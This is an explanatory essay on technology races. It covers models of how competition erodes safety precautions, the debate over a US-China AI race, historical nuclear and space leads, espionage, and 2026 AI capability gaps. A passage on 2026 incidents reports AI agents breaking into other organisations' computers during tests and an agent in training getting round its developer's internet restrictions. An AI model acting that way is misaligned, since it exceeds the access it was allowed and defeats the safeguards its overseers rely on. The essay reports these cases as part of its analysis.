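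Real research is less predictable, so a follower always has some chance of winning. Christopher Harris and John Vickers allowed for this in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987). In their main model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap between them narrows. Effort is therefore greatest when the two are level, and the follower tends to fall further behind.

Laboratory experiments give this theory mixed support. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, players invested most when they were tied, less when they were ahead and least when they were behind. But Daniel Zizzo's earlier test of the Harris and Vickers model, also titled *Racing with uncertainty*, found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were reasonably close behind, and that the size of the gap mostly did not have the predicted effect.

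The Moon race fits the theory better than it first appears. Kennedy deliberately picked a goal so distant that the Soviet head start counted for little, which gave the Americans a chance to leapfrog the Soviets. That chance explains why the United States increased its effort in 1961 although it was behind, which the theory would not otherwise predict.

### Why racers cut corners

In a patent race, the worst outcome for a company is to lose its investment. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the winner might cause a disaster for everyone. The paper is about AI, but its model applies to any dangerous technology with a large reward for coming first.

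In the model, *n* teams compete. Each has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

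Consider two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2. If neither knows anybody's capability, including its own, each wins half the time. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*µ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e*. But it also makes its existing wins more dangerous, which costs ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ / (e × n) = 2 / (1 × 2) = 1

Both teams therefore take every precaution, and there is no disaster.

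If each team learns its own capability, weaker teams have to take more risk. In equilibrium, a team with capability *c* chooses a safety level of *s* = *c*/2, so a team of average capability takes only half the possible precautions. Averaged over all the possible winners, the chance of disaster is 33 per cent.

If everyone's capability is public, the average chance of disaster rises to 42 per cent, because the leader can be only as careful as its lead over the second team allows. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.5 and its rival's is 1.2. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the rival could win by choosing anything below 0.2, and with *e* = 1 it would rather take that gamble than lose. The leader is secure only if it cuts its safety to 0.3, the size of the gap.

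The same formulas show the effect of less enmity or more teams, again with *µ* = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Each knows its own capability | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The result about information is less general than the results about enmity and numbers. Armstrong and his colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins, so a team can be sure that a small sacrifice of safety will put it ahead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, include luck and use a number *m* for how decisive a small advantage is. With two states, one of them ahead by 0.5, the stronger wins 62 per cent of the time if *m* is 1 and more than 99 per cent of the time if *m* is 10. When capabilities are made public, states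 that turn out to be far apart compete less, while states that turn out to be close sacrifice safety. They find that the first effect is usually larger, so public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive.

Once a race is under way, it also matters whether each side knows that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that keep advancing a technology until each chooses to stop, while the risk of a disaster that would ruin both persists or grows. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each sees immediately what the other has done, neither goes past a certain point. If they find out too slowly, both may race on until disaster is certain, since a firm that stops can't count on its rival to stop soon afterwards. The same happens if each strongly suspects that the other would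 never stop. Faster news doesn't always help, because a firm may then wait for its rival to stop first.

### Structural biologists in a hurry

Most evidence about cutting corners comes from such models, but the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein measured corner-cutting among working scientists. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025) they studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and usually want to publish first. The field suits the question because a public database records when a team collected its data, when it submitted its structure and how well the structure fits the data.

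Hill and Stein used what was known about each protein beforehand to predict how much attention its structure would attract. The more promising proteins drew more competitors, and scientists finished those structures faster but at lower quality. Promising proteins might also be harder to study, so Hill and Stein looked at scientists in large publicly funded consortia, who had less to gain from publishing first. Among them, a protein's promise was less strongly linked to poor quality, which suggests that competition caused much of the drop in quality.

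Many of the scientists also overestimated how much they would gain by finishing first. In a separate study, Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to a structure received only about a fifth fewer citations than the winners. These results show that competition makes professionals less careful. But a poor protein structure harms few people and can be redone, so the results don't show how much risk professionals would accept if a mistake could kill them.

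In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which used an imaginary AI race, participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Followers may therefore invest less than leaders while taking more risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competition between states, suggests that whether followers take more risks depends on how hostile the rivals are. In the model, when the rivals are only moderately hostile, the weaker one does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

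### Should a country race to build advanced AI?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that the United States and its allies must build superintelligence before China does. Two replies, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), accept much of his view of AI but reject his conclusion. The second is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that equals the most competent people at every mental task.

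**The winner would dominate everyone else.** Aschenbrenner compares the advantage from superintelligence to the technological lead of 20 to 30 years that the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He expects AI to compress decades of military research into a few years, so that the leader could even find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons.

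Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a project can be first without being far enough ahead. If AI improves in many small steps, the winner may need to be fifteen steps in front, and rivals could prevent that by stealing its models or sabotaging its data centres. Katzke and Futerman accept the premise but use it to argue against racing. If a country's rivals believe its project will leave them defenceless, they have a strong reason to attack it before it is finished.

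Aschenbrenner points out that China can make adequate chips, builds power stations much faster than the United States, and could steal American methods, which are all reasons to think it could compete. His evidence that China will race is weaker, because he writes about what will happen "if and when" its government takes superintelligence seriously.

In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum judged that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and companies were still giving many models away. In October, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung wrote in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They could be wrong, because a government may hide such a project. But if they are right, an American sprint could turn an imagined race into a real one, much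 as the supposed missile gap did.

**A large lead can make AI safer, but getting and holding one is risky.** Aschenbrenner argues that a country two years ahead could spend six months on safety and still win, but one two months ahead could not. Armstrong's model supports him, since a leader far in front can take more precautions. But a country has to hurry to get that lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum calculate that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Katzke and Futerman also argue that the lead itself is the most likely thing to provoke an attack.

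Aschenbrenner thinks any treaty would be unstable, because a country that secretly broke it might gain a permanent advantage in months. That would make the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman consider it a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Which description is right depends on the payoffs each side assumes.

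| Payoffs to one country | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

These numbers are illustrative, but they show how much each argument depends on its assumptions. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, Katzke and Futerman's payoffs imply that a country should also hold back when 10*p* is greater than 2*p* + (1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above 11 per cent. If winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, *p* would have to be above 50 per cent.

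Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision is weaker than they suggest. Under it, winning alone is worth no more than mutual restraint, but racing is still better for a country if its rival races and no worse if its rival doesn't. A country would hold back only if it were certain that its rival would too, or if its own restraint made the rival less likely to race. They make the second argument, and their case depends on it.

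Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a rational government would race. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent risk of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they regard the two outcomes as equally bad, they will build it. Only better information about China's intentions, or an agreement they could verify, would change their decision.

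The disagreement therefore depends heavily on whether each side can verify what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman think that inspectors could recognise a superintelligence project because it would need enormous facilities and look unlike ordinary commercial AI. Inspection would not help with a system as cheap as the one Byrnes expects. The case against racing is strongest if advanced AI needs large, visible organisations and each side doubts that the other has begun. It is weakest if a rival is already racing and nobody can check whether it has stopped.

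### Can competitors slow down? The test of 2026

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic described a trust dilemma at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

The next month Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Race theory predicts this behaviour from a company with rivals close behind.

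Two companies did pause some of their training that summer, after accidents of their own. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the computers of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after its models breached three organisations in misconfigured tests.

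Neither company waited for the other, which seems to contradict the theory. But these accidents threatened the companies as well as everyone else, because they could lead to lawsuits, regulation and loss of trust, and a company has its own reasons to fix a fault that could ruin it. The pauses were also short, and OpenAI began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same and that Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety. Nobody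 had promised to stop, but evaluators could give each company better information about the others, which Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests is valuable.

OpenAI's next pause went further. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training got round the company's internet restrictions on 20 September. OpenAI then suspended all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools, and said it would resume only when it was confident in its safeguards. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

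Its rival Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on the 30th. One company can therefore pause without the others following. The dates don't show that either rival sped up to take advantage, since both must have prepared their releases well beforehand.

A company that shelves a release can also keep advancing the frontier in private, and its competitors cannot easily tell how far it has gone. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released.

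Governments moved towards coordination without requiring anyone to slow down. In late September the United States and China agreed to hold talks on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November. On 29 September six American technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force. A November 2026 paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies a model of racing to this accord. It divides the pressure to keep racing into impatience, the danger each company imposes on the others, and the contest for the prize. Auditors might reveal some of the danger, but they would not remove the reward for coming first.

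## How long a lead lasts

The argument about racing depends partly on how long leads have lasted. Choosing a different milestone can turn a lead of months into one of years, and sometimes changes who was ahead.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed the years in which countries reached several military and space technologies. Ord adapts part of this list. Besides the atomic bomb, it gives 1952 and 1953 for the American and Soviet hydrogen bombs, and 1959 and 1960 for their intercontinental missiles. Whole years are too coarse to measure leads this short, but the dates of the tests and flights are well known.

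| Milestone | First | Second | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb test | United States, 16 July 1945 | Soviet Union, 29 August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb test, loose definition | United States, 1 November 1952 | Soviet Union, 12 August 1953 | 9 months |
| Hydrogen bomb test, strict definition | United States, 1 November 1952 | Soviet Union, 22 November 1955 | 37 months |
| Hydrogen bomb dropped from an aircraft | Soviet Union, 22 November 1955 | United States, 21 May 1956 | 6 months |
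| Intercontinental missile, full-range test | Soviet Union, 21 August 1957 | United States, 28 November 1958 | 15 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, 4 October 1957 | United States, 31 January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, 12 April 1961 | United States, 5 May 1961 | 23 days |
| Person in orbit | Soviet Union, 12 April 1961 | United States, 20 February 1962 | 10 months |

The Soviet test of 1953 used fusion but, as Ord notes, got most of its power from fission. The first "true" Soviet hydrogen bomb came two years later. But the American device of 1952 was the size of a small building, so it wasn't a usable weapon. The Soviet Union was the first to drop a hydrogen bomb from an aircraft, although the United States already had some ready for use.

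Bostrom's dates for missiles put the United States a year ahead, while the test dates put the Soviet Union fifteen months ahead. His dates appear to mark when each country had missiles ready to fire. Both are reasonable milestones for measuring the lead.

Such a list also leaves out any lead that hasn't ended. The United States landed people on the Moon in 1969 and no other country has done so yet, so that lead has lasted 57 years so far. An average of completed leads will therefore be too low.

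The shortest leads in the table came from parallel work rather than fast copying. The United States launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union, too soon to have copied the launcher, because Wernher von Braun's team in the American army already had a suitable rocket when the first Soviet satellite went up. France, which was not so far along, launched its first satellite in November 1965, eight years after the Soviet Union. A short lead may therefore mean only that two parties were working at the same time, and may be weak evidence of how quickly an outsider could catch up.

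### How followers catch up

A follower first learns that the technology can be built. Before 1945, a government that paid for an atomic bomb programme might lose everything it spent, and Ord compares it to a bidder in an auction where the losers also have to pay. If a bomb is worth $5 billion to a government and the programme costs $2 billion, the government should pay only if it thinks the chance of success is above 40 per cent. Hiroshima removed most of the doubt, and the Soviet Union immediately expanded its programme.

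Soviet physicists had already guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb, because the names of prominent scientists had disappeared from the journals. In early 1942 spies reported that the United States, Britain and Germany all had programmes, and the Soviet government increased its effort that year.

Followers can also read what the leader publishes. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government released the Smyth Report, which described isotope separation, reactors and the production of plutonium but left out implosion. Groves had commissioned it because he expected his scientists to talk once they went home. The report made clear what they could discuss and what would get them prosecuted.

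The Soviets already knew most of what was in the report and used it mainly to check what their spies had told them. But the first version contained a sentence on reactor poisoning, in which a by-product of fission absorbs neutrons and can shut the reactor down. The Americans removed this sentence from the next version, and Soviet readers who compared the two line by line realised that it must be important.

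Publication helps only people who know what to look for. In 1940 an American journal published a Soviet measurement of graphite that could have corrected the German mistake, but the Germans apparently never noticed it. The same year an American group published its discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. The Soviets didn't use that article until three years later, after spies had told them why plutonium mattered.

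Those spies gave the Soviets 10,000 typed pages in total, by one Soviet estimate. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD Committee's report at about the time American scientists were first seeing its findings. In March 1943 the Soviets learned that reactors would make plutonium and that plutonium could be used in a bomb, an idea they had not had themselves. By October 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had gone to Los Alamos with the British mission, had given them a very detailed description of the implosion bomb.

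A follower can also hire or seize the people who did the work. After the Second World War the Soviet Union took the German chemist Nikolaus Riehl, who helped it make uranium metal pure enough for reactors. The Austrian Gernot Zippe worked on centrifuges there as a prisoner. After his release, the University of Virginia employed him and he rebuilt the Soviet machine largely from memory, which gave the United States the Soviet method.

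### What spying was worth

The usual estimate, which Ord repeats, is that spying probably saved the Soviet Union one to two years in building the bomb. The historian Richard Rhodes puts it at two, reasoning that the Soviets learned about plutonium in March 1943 and would otherwise not have done so until August 1945. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway concluded that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence. The American lead would then have lasted between five and a half and seven and a half years.

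A Soviet test in September 1951 supports the earlier end of Holloway's range. The first Soviet bomb had been a copy of the American one, but the bomb tested in 1951 was a Soviet design that weighed about half as much and was nearly twice as powerful. Its designers had learned a good deal from building the copy, though, so the test doesn't prove that they could have done as well without it.

Fuchs's description of the bomb may have saved the Soviet Union less time than the news about plutonium two years earlier. The country was very short of uranium, and Igor Kurchatov, who ran its programme, thought that uranium captured in Germany brought forward the first plutonium reactor by about a year. Even with Fuchs's description, the Soviets could not build a bomb until that reactor had run long enough to produce the plutonium for it.

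Stolen documents are also less useful if part of the skill can't be written down. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made this argument in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Tacit knowledge is what people learn by doing a job, usually alongside someone who already does it well. American weapons designers told them the work depended heavily on judgement, which newcomers took years to acquire. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if a whole generation of designers retired without training successors, the world would partly lose the ability to build these weapons.

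The early programmes seem to support them, because the countries with inside knowledge of the American bomb took longer than the Americans had. Groves took 34 months. The Soviet Union, even with Fuchs's description, took 48 months from the start of its crash programme in August 1945. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos but took 69 months from its decision in January 1947.

But tacit knowledge is only one possible reason. Both countries were much poorer than the United States and had been badly damaged by the war, and neither was still fighting for its survival. The Soviets also repeated many of the calculations they had stolen, since they couldn't be sure the papers were genuine.

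Tacit knowledge evidently slows followers down, but a country with good scientists and enough money can acquire its own. Starting in 1964, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from public sources. After about two and a half years they had a design for an implosion bomb that the laboratory considered workable. They were not asked to build it, though, and know-how probably matters most in manufacturing. China went from an atomic bomb in 1964 to a hydrogen bomb in 1967, faster than any of the four countries that had built atomic bombs before it, and it had a hydrogen bomb before France did.

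AI changes what a thief gains, because a stolen model is a finished product that anyone with enough chips can run straight away. The thief would still need know-how to train a better one.

### AI leads in 2026

Most measurements of AI leads compare closed models, which companies run on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best closed models are American and most of the best open ones are Chinese, so people often use the same figures for the gap between the United States and China.

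Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch found that between January and May 2026 the best open models were on average four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones. Its previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months and about 7 points. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models had earlier taken more than a year to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

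The leading American companies are much closer to one another. On Epoch's scores, Google and OpenAI overtook each other four times in under four months. Google's best model passed OpenAI's on 18 November 2025, OpenAI went back in front on 11 December, and Google moved ahead again on 19 February 2026 for two weeks, until OpenAI passed it on 5 March. Some of these changes may not be real, because the uncertainty range for each score spans ten points or more, and the December change rested on less than one point.

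The other estimates of how far open or Chinese models are behind vary widely.

| Test | Who is compared | Gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's general index | Open and closed | 4 months | January to May 2026 |
| Nine public tests | Open and closed | 4 to 6 months | Spring 2026 |
| Eight private tests | Open and closed | 8 to 10 months | Spring 2026 |
| Epoch's furniture-assembly test | Open and closed | about 7 months | September 2026 |
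| Epoch's cyber index | Open and closed | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
| LiveBench | Chinese and American | 3 per cent | September 2026 |
| Artificial Analysis index | Chinese and American | 47 points against 65 | November 2026 |

*How far behind are open models*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports the difference between public and private tests. Developers can train on the questions in a public test, deliberately or not, and their models then do better on it than on new problems. Private tests are therefore a better guide, but they may exaggerate the gap between open and closed models. Testers often use outside companies to run the open models, and those companies sometimes run them badly. OpenAI also had access to some of the questions in one private test, which could have raised the scores of closed models.

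How long a lead lasts also depends on the kind of task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports longer lags on cyber tasks and on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture. The UK AI Security Institute estimates a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, which is compatible with Epoch's estimate.

Estimates also disagree because a lag in months is usually measured backwards, as the time since a closed model first reached the level that the best open model has now. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in June that the open model GLM-5.2, with 51 points on the Artificial Analysis index, had matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. But the best closed model was at 60 by then, and nobody could know how long open models would take to reach that score. A lag measured backwards leaves out such unfinished gaps, just as a list of historical leads leaves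 out the Moon.

In Epoch's figures, open models were four months behind, measured by how long ago closed models reached the same level. But Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Measured by the time OpenAI took to cover that distance, open models were about eight months behind.

Percentages are the most misleading of these measures. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which the American lead on LiveBench fell from 15 per cent early in 2026 to 9 per cent in May and 3 per cent after a September release. Anthropic's model scored 83.4 and DeepSeek's 81.1. If the maximum is 100, the same scores mean that DeepSeek's model lost about 14 per cent more marks than Anthropic's. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models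 may fall behind* reported that the best Chinese model was 28 per cent below the best American one on the harder Artificial Analysis index in late November.

Results also depend on the month in which models are compared. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) cited Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI among those who thought China was erasing the American lead that year. But it also reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had fallen from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September because four American companies had released better models.

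All these comparisons also leave out unreleased models, such as the one that wrote OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts, so the true lead may be longer than the measured one.

### Distillation and export controls

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one, is a new way of catching up. It resembles publication, because the leader has to let customers see its model's answers to sell them. It can also resemble espionage, because the American companies forbid it. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, the maker of the GLM models. In July, Moonshot had denied that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and credited changes to the model's design.

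The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reported in November that better defences against distillation had helped to delay Z.AI's next flagship model. If so, distillation had been saving the company time. But the report relied on unnamed sources. American companies also have reason to attribute their rivals' progress to copying, and a company that has missed a deadline has reason to blame somebody else for the delay.

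An American export control that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that blocking distillation, or training on another model's answers, would have a quicker effect, because developers use it mainly to refine a model they have already built. Limits on computing would do more harm to the large training runs that produce a new flagship model.

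Moonshot expects losing all its overseas computing to stretch the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more. Suppose each new model is four months behind the leader at release, and the leader improves steadily. With a release every six months, the company's lag grows from four months to ten before the next model arrives, and averages seven. With a release every twelve months, the lag grows to sixteen months and averages ten. Slower releases would therefore add three months to the average lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before.

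This roughly matches a Tom's Hardware report that a Chinese lag of three to six months might grow to nine. The effect will differ between companies, because Moonshot depends heavily on rented American chips while Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with the Chinese chip maker Huawei. The controls also give Chinese companies a stronger reason to make domestic chips work, so a longer lag in 2027 might not last.

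### Whether being first matters

A lead of a few months may be worth little if a technology's value comes from using it widely. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such comparisons often object that AI is a general-purpose technology, useful throughout the economy, while a nuclear weapon has one narrow use.

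The political scientist Jeffrey Ding developed this point into a theory of national power in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that general-purpose technologies change the balance between countries mainly through diffusion, their slow spread into ordinary firms. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, the most advanced science-based industry of the time, but the United States became the stronger economy. Ding gives much of the credit to machine tools and the large number of ordinary engineers who could use them. Japan led in memory chips in the 1980s but did not become the leading economic power, because American firms made wider use of computers.

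If AI follows this pattern, a country should worry less about being four months behind and more about training people to use the models it has. Open-weight models strengthen Ding's case, since a country can adopt a good model without building it. But his examples unfolded over decades, which gave followers plenty of time to copy the leader, so they are weaker evidence about a technology that might give a military advantage before it has spread through the economy.

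A short lead could also matter more if AI speeds up its own development. Suppose capability doubles every *d* months and the follower stays *L* months behind. The leader's advantage is then

Leader's capability / follower's capability = 2^(L/d)

The same lead in time gives a larger advantage in capability when progress is faster. If capability doubles every year, a leader four months ahead is 1.26 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every four months, the leader is twice as capable, and if it doubles every month, sixteen times.

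This reply to Ding holds only if progress accelerates a great deal and the leader meanwhile keeps its newest methods and models from followers. Spies, departing employees and distillation would all shorten *L*. The leader would also need to use its advantage before the follower reached the same level. The United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs for four years, but in mid-1947 it had only about thirteen and could not have relied on them to defeat the Soviet Union. An AI company can copy its software in minutes, whereas Groves had to wait for more plutonium. But the company would still need chips to run the copies and factories to turn their designs into weapons.

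## Whether a small group can reach the AI frontier

People arguing about AI call the lone-inventor model "brain in a box in a basement", where the box is an ordinary computer. Small groups of AI researchers have several times made important advances with little money, but the clearest examples date from before 2018.

### The debate of 2008

In 2008 Yudkowsky expected that a small team might one day write a program good enough at AI research to improve itself, with each improvement making it better at finding the next. As *Foom & Doom 1* summarises the scenario, the program could go from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months, on very little hardware. One of Yudkowsky's precedents was human evolution, in which apparently modest changes to an ape's brain led to a species that took over the planet.

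Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools, use the improved tools to improve them again, and keep the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Groups of tools often help improve one another, but the burst of progress usually ends quickly. By his count, no more than three such bursts in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

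The closest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents to an audience of a thousand professionals. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have saved them, because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which build up in a large community of builders and users.

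Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools were not recursive enough. A better text editor saves an engineer time, but it doesn't change the brain that does the designing. A program that rewrote its own methods of thinking would not have that limit.

Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The gap grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices or if winning once makes it easier to win again, and it shrinks if information leaks and rivals use shared standards. Yudkowsky accepted all of these and added how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its next improvement. They disagreed mainly about which of these conditions would matter most in AI.

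Hanson also expected an AI to need an enormous amount of knowledge, and he admired Cyc, a project whose staff had spent more than twenty years entering common-sense facts by hand. He was right that knowledge matters, since today's language models learn from trillions of words. But they acquire that knowledge through a fairly simple general method, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

### Could a new algorithm make the picture true?

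Byrnes thinks a small group might still reach the AI frontier, although many researchers believe the success of large language models has ruled this out. He expects brain-like AI to replace these models. He regards the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, as one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. The design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, and little evolution separates us from chimpanzees, yet this design was enough for people to invent farming, science and rockets. He concludes that a fairly simple method of this kind exists and that nobody has found it yet.

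He expects superintelligence to follow soon after such a method becomes useful, because the method would not learn by imitation. Language models learn mainly by imitating human text, and he thinks this makes them capable quickly but gives them no clear way past what people already know. He compares the new method to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that took very little more.

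Byrnes also expects the method to need a thousandth of the training compute that language models used in 2022. PaLM, Google's largest language model that year, took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations to train. If a gaming chip can sustain 10^14 operations a second, the time it would need for a thousandth of that is

Training time = 2.5 × 10^21 / 10^14 = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days

About twenty such gaming chips could finish training in two weeks, the time Byrnes thinks plausible. A small company, or even a hobbyist, could afford them.

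An obvious objection is that someone would already have found a method this powerful. Byrnes replies that nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, despite a long-standing million-dollar prize, and that this doesn't mean the proof must be complicated. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that a simple idea can stay hidden, not that this one exists. It also doesn't show that a small group has an advantage in the search, because large companies can pay people to look for new algorithms too.

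He also argues that anyone who expects gradual progress has to name the bottleneck that would hold the new method back once it began to look impressive, and he can't think of one. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because engineers often discover a bottleneck only when they hit it. At Los Alamos, for example, nobody had planned for the impurity in reactor-made plutonium that made the gun design unworkable.

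Byrnes guesses that human-level AI will take another 5 to 25 years, so a few more years of progress by large companies would be only weak evidence against his view. He also predicts that language models will never conceive and run a billion-dollar company without human help, which is easier to test.

### From two graphics cards to a million chips

AlexNet is the closest AI has come to a "brain in a box", a powerful system built by a few people on modest hardware. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered it in a 2012 contest in which programs identified the objects in photographs. It made errors on 15.3 per cent of the images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Krizhevsky had trained it for about six days on two gaming graphics cards that cost roughly $500 each.

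The AlexNet team depended on other people's work. The contest it won used ImageNet, a collection of photographs that Fei-Fei Li's group had built by paying tens of thousands of online workers to label them. A Swiss laboratory had also won image-recognition contests in 2011 with similar programs run on graphics cards. AlexNet supports the claim that a few people with little money can reach the frontier, but somebody else would probably have done the same thing soon afterwards.

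In 2017, eight researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. They trained their larger version in three and a half days on eight chips. By Hanson's list, the Transformer was a crucial choice that can put one competitor far ahead. But the information leaked almost immediately because the researchers published it, and Google's rivals could build on the design without paying for the research.

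| System | Year | Names on the paper | Training compute (FLOP, estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 3 | 5 × 10^17 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 8 | 2 × 10^19 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 31 | 3 × 10^23 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 280 | 2 × 10^25 |

Training GPT-4 took roughly 40 million times as many operations as training AlexNet, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said it had cost more than $100 million. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 names more than 3,000 people. Such lists are only a rough guide to the number of researchers, because recent ones include lawyers, product staff and people who kept the computers running.

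The companies also own or rent far more chips than any one training run needs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power five American developers were using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Developer | Estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
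| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

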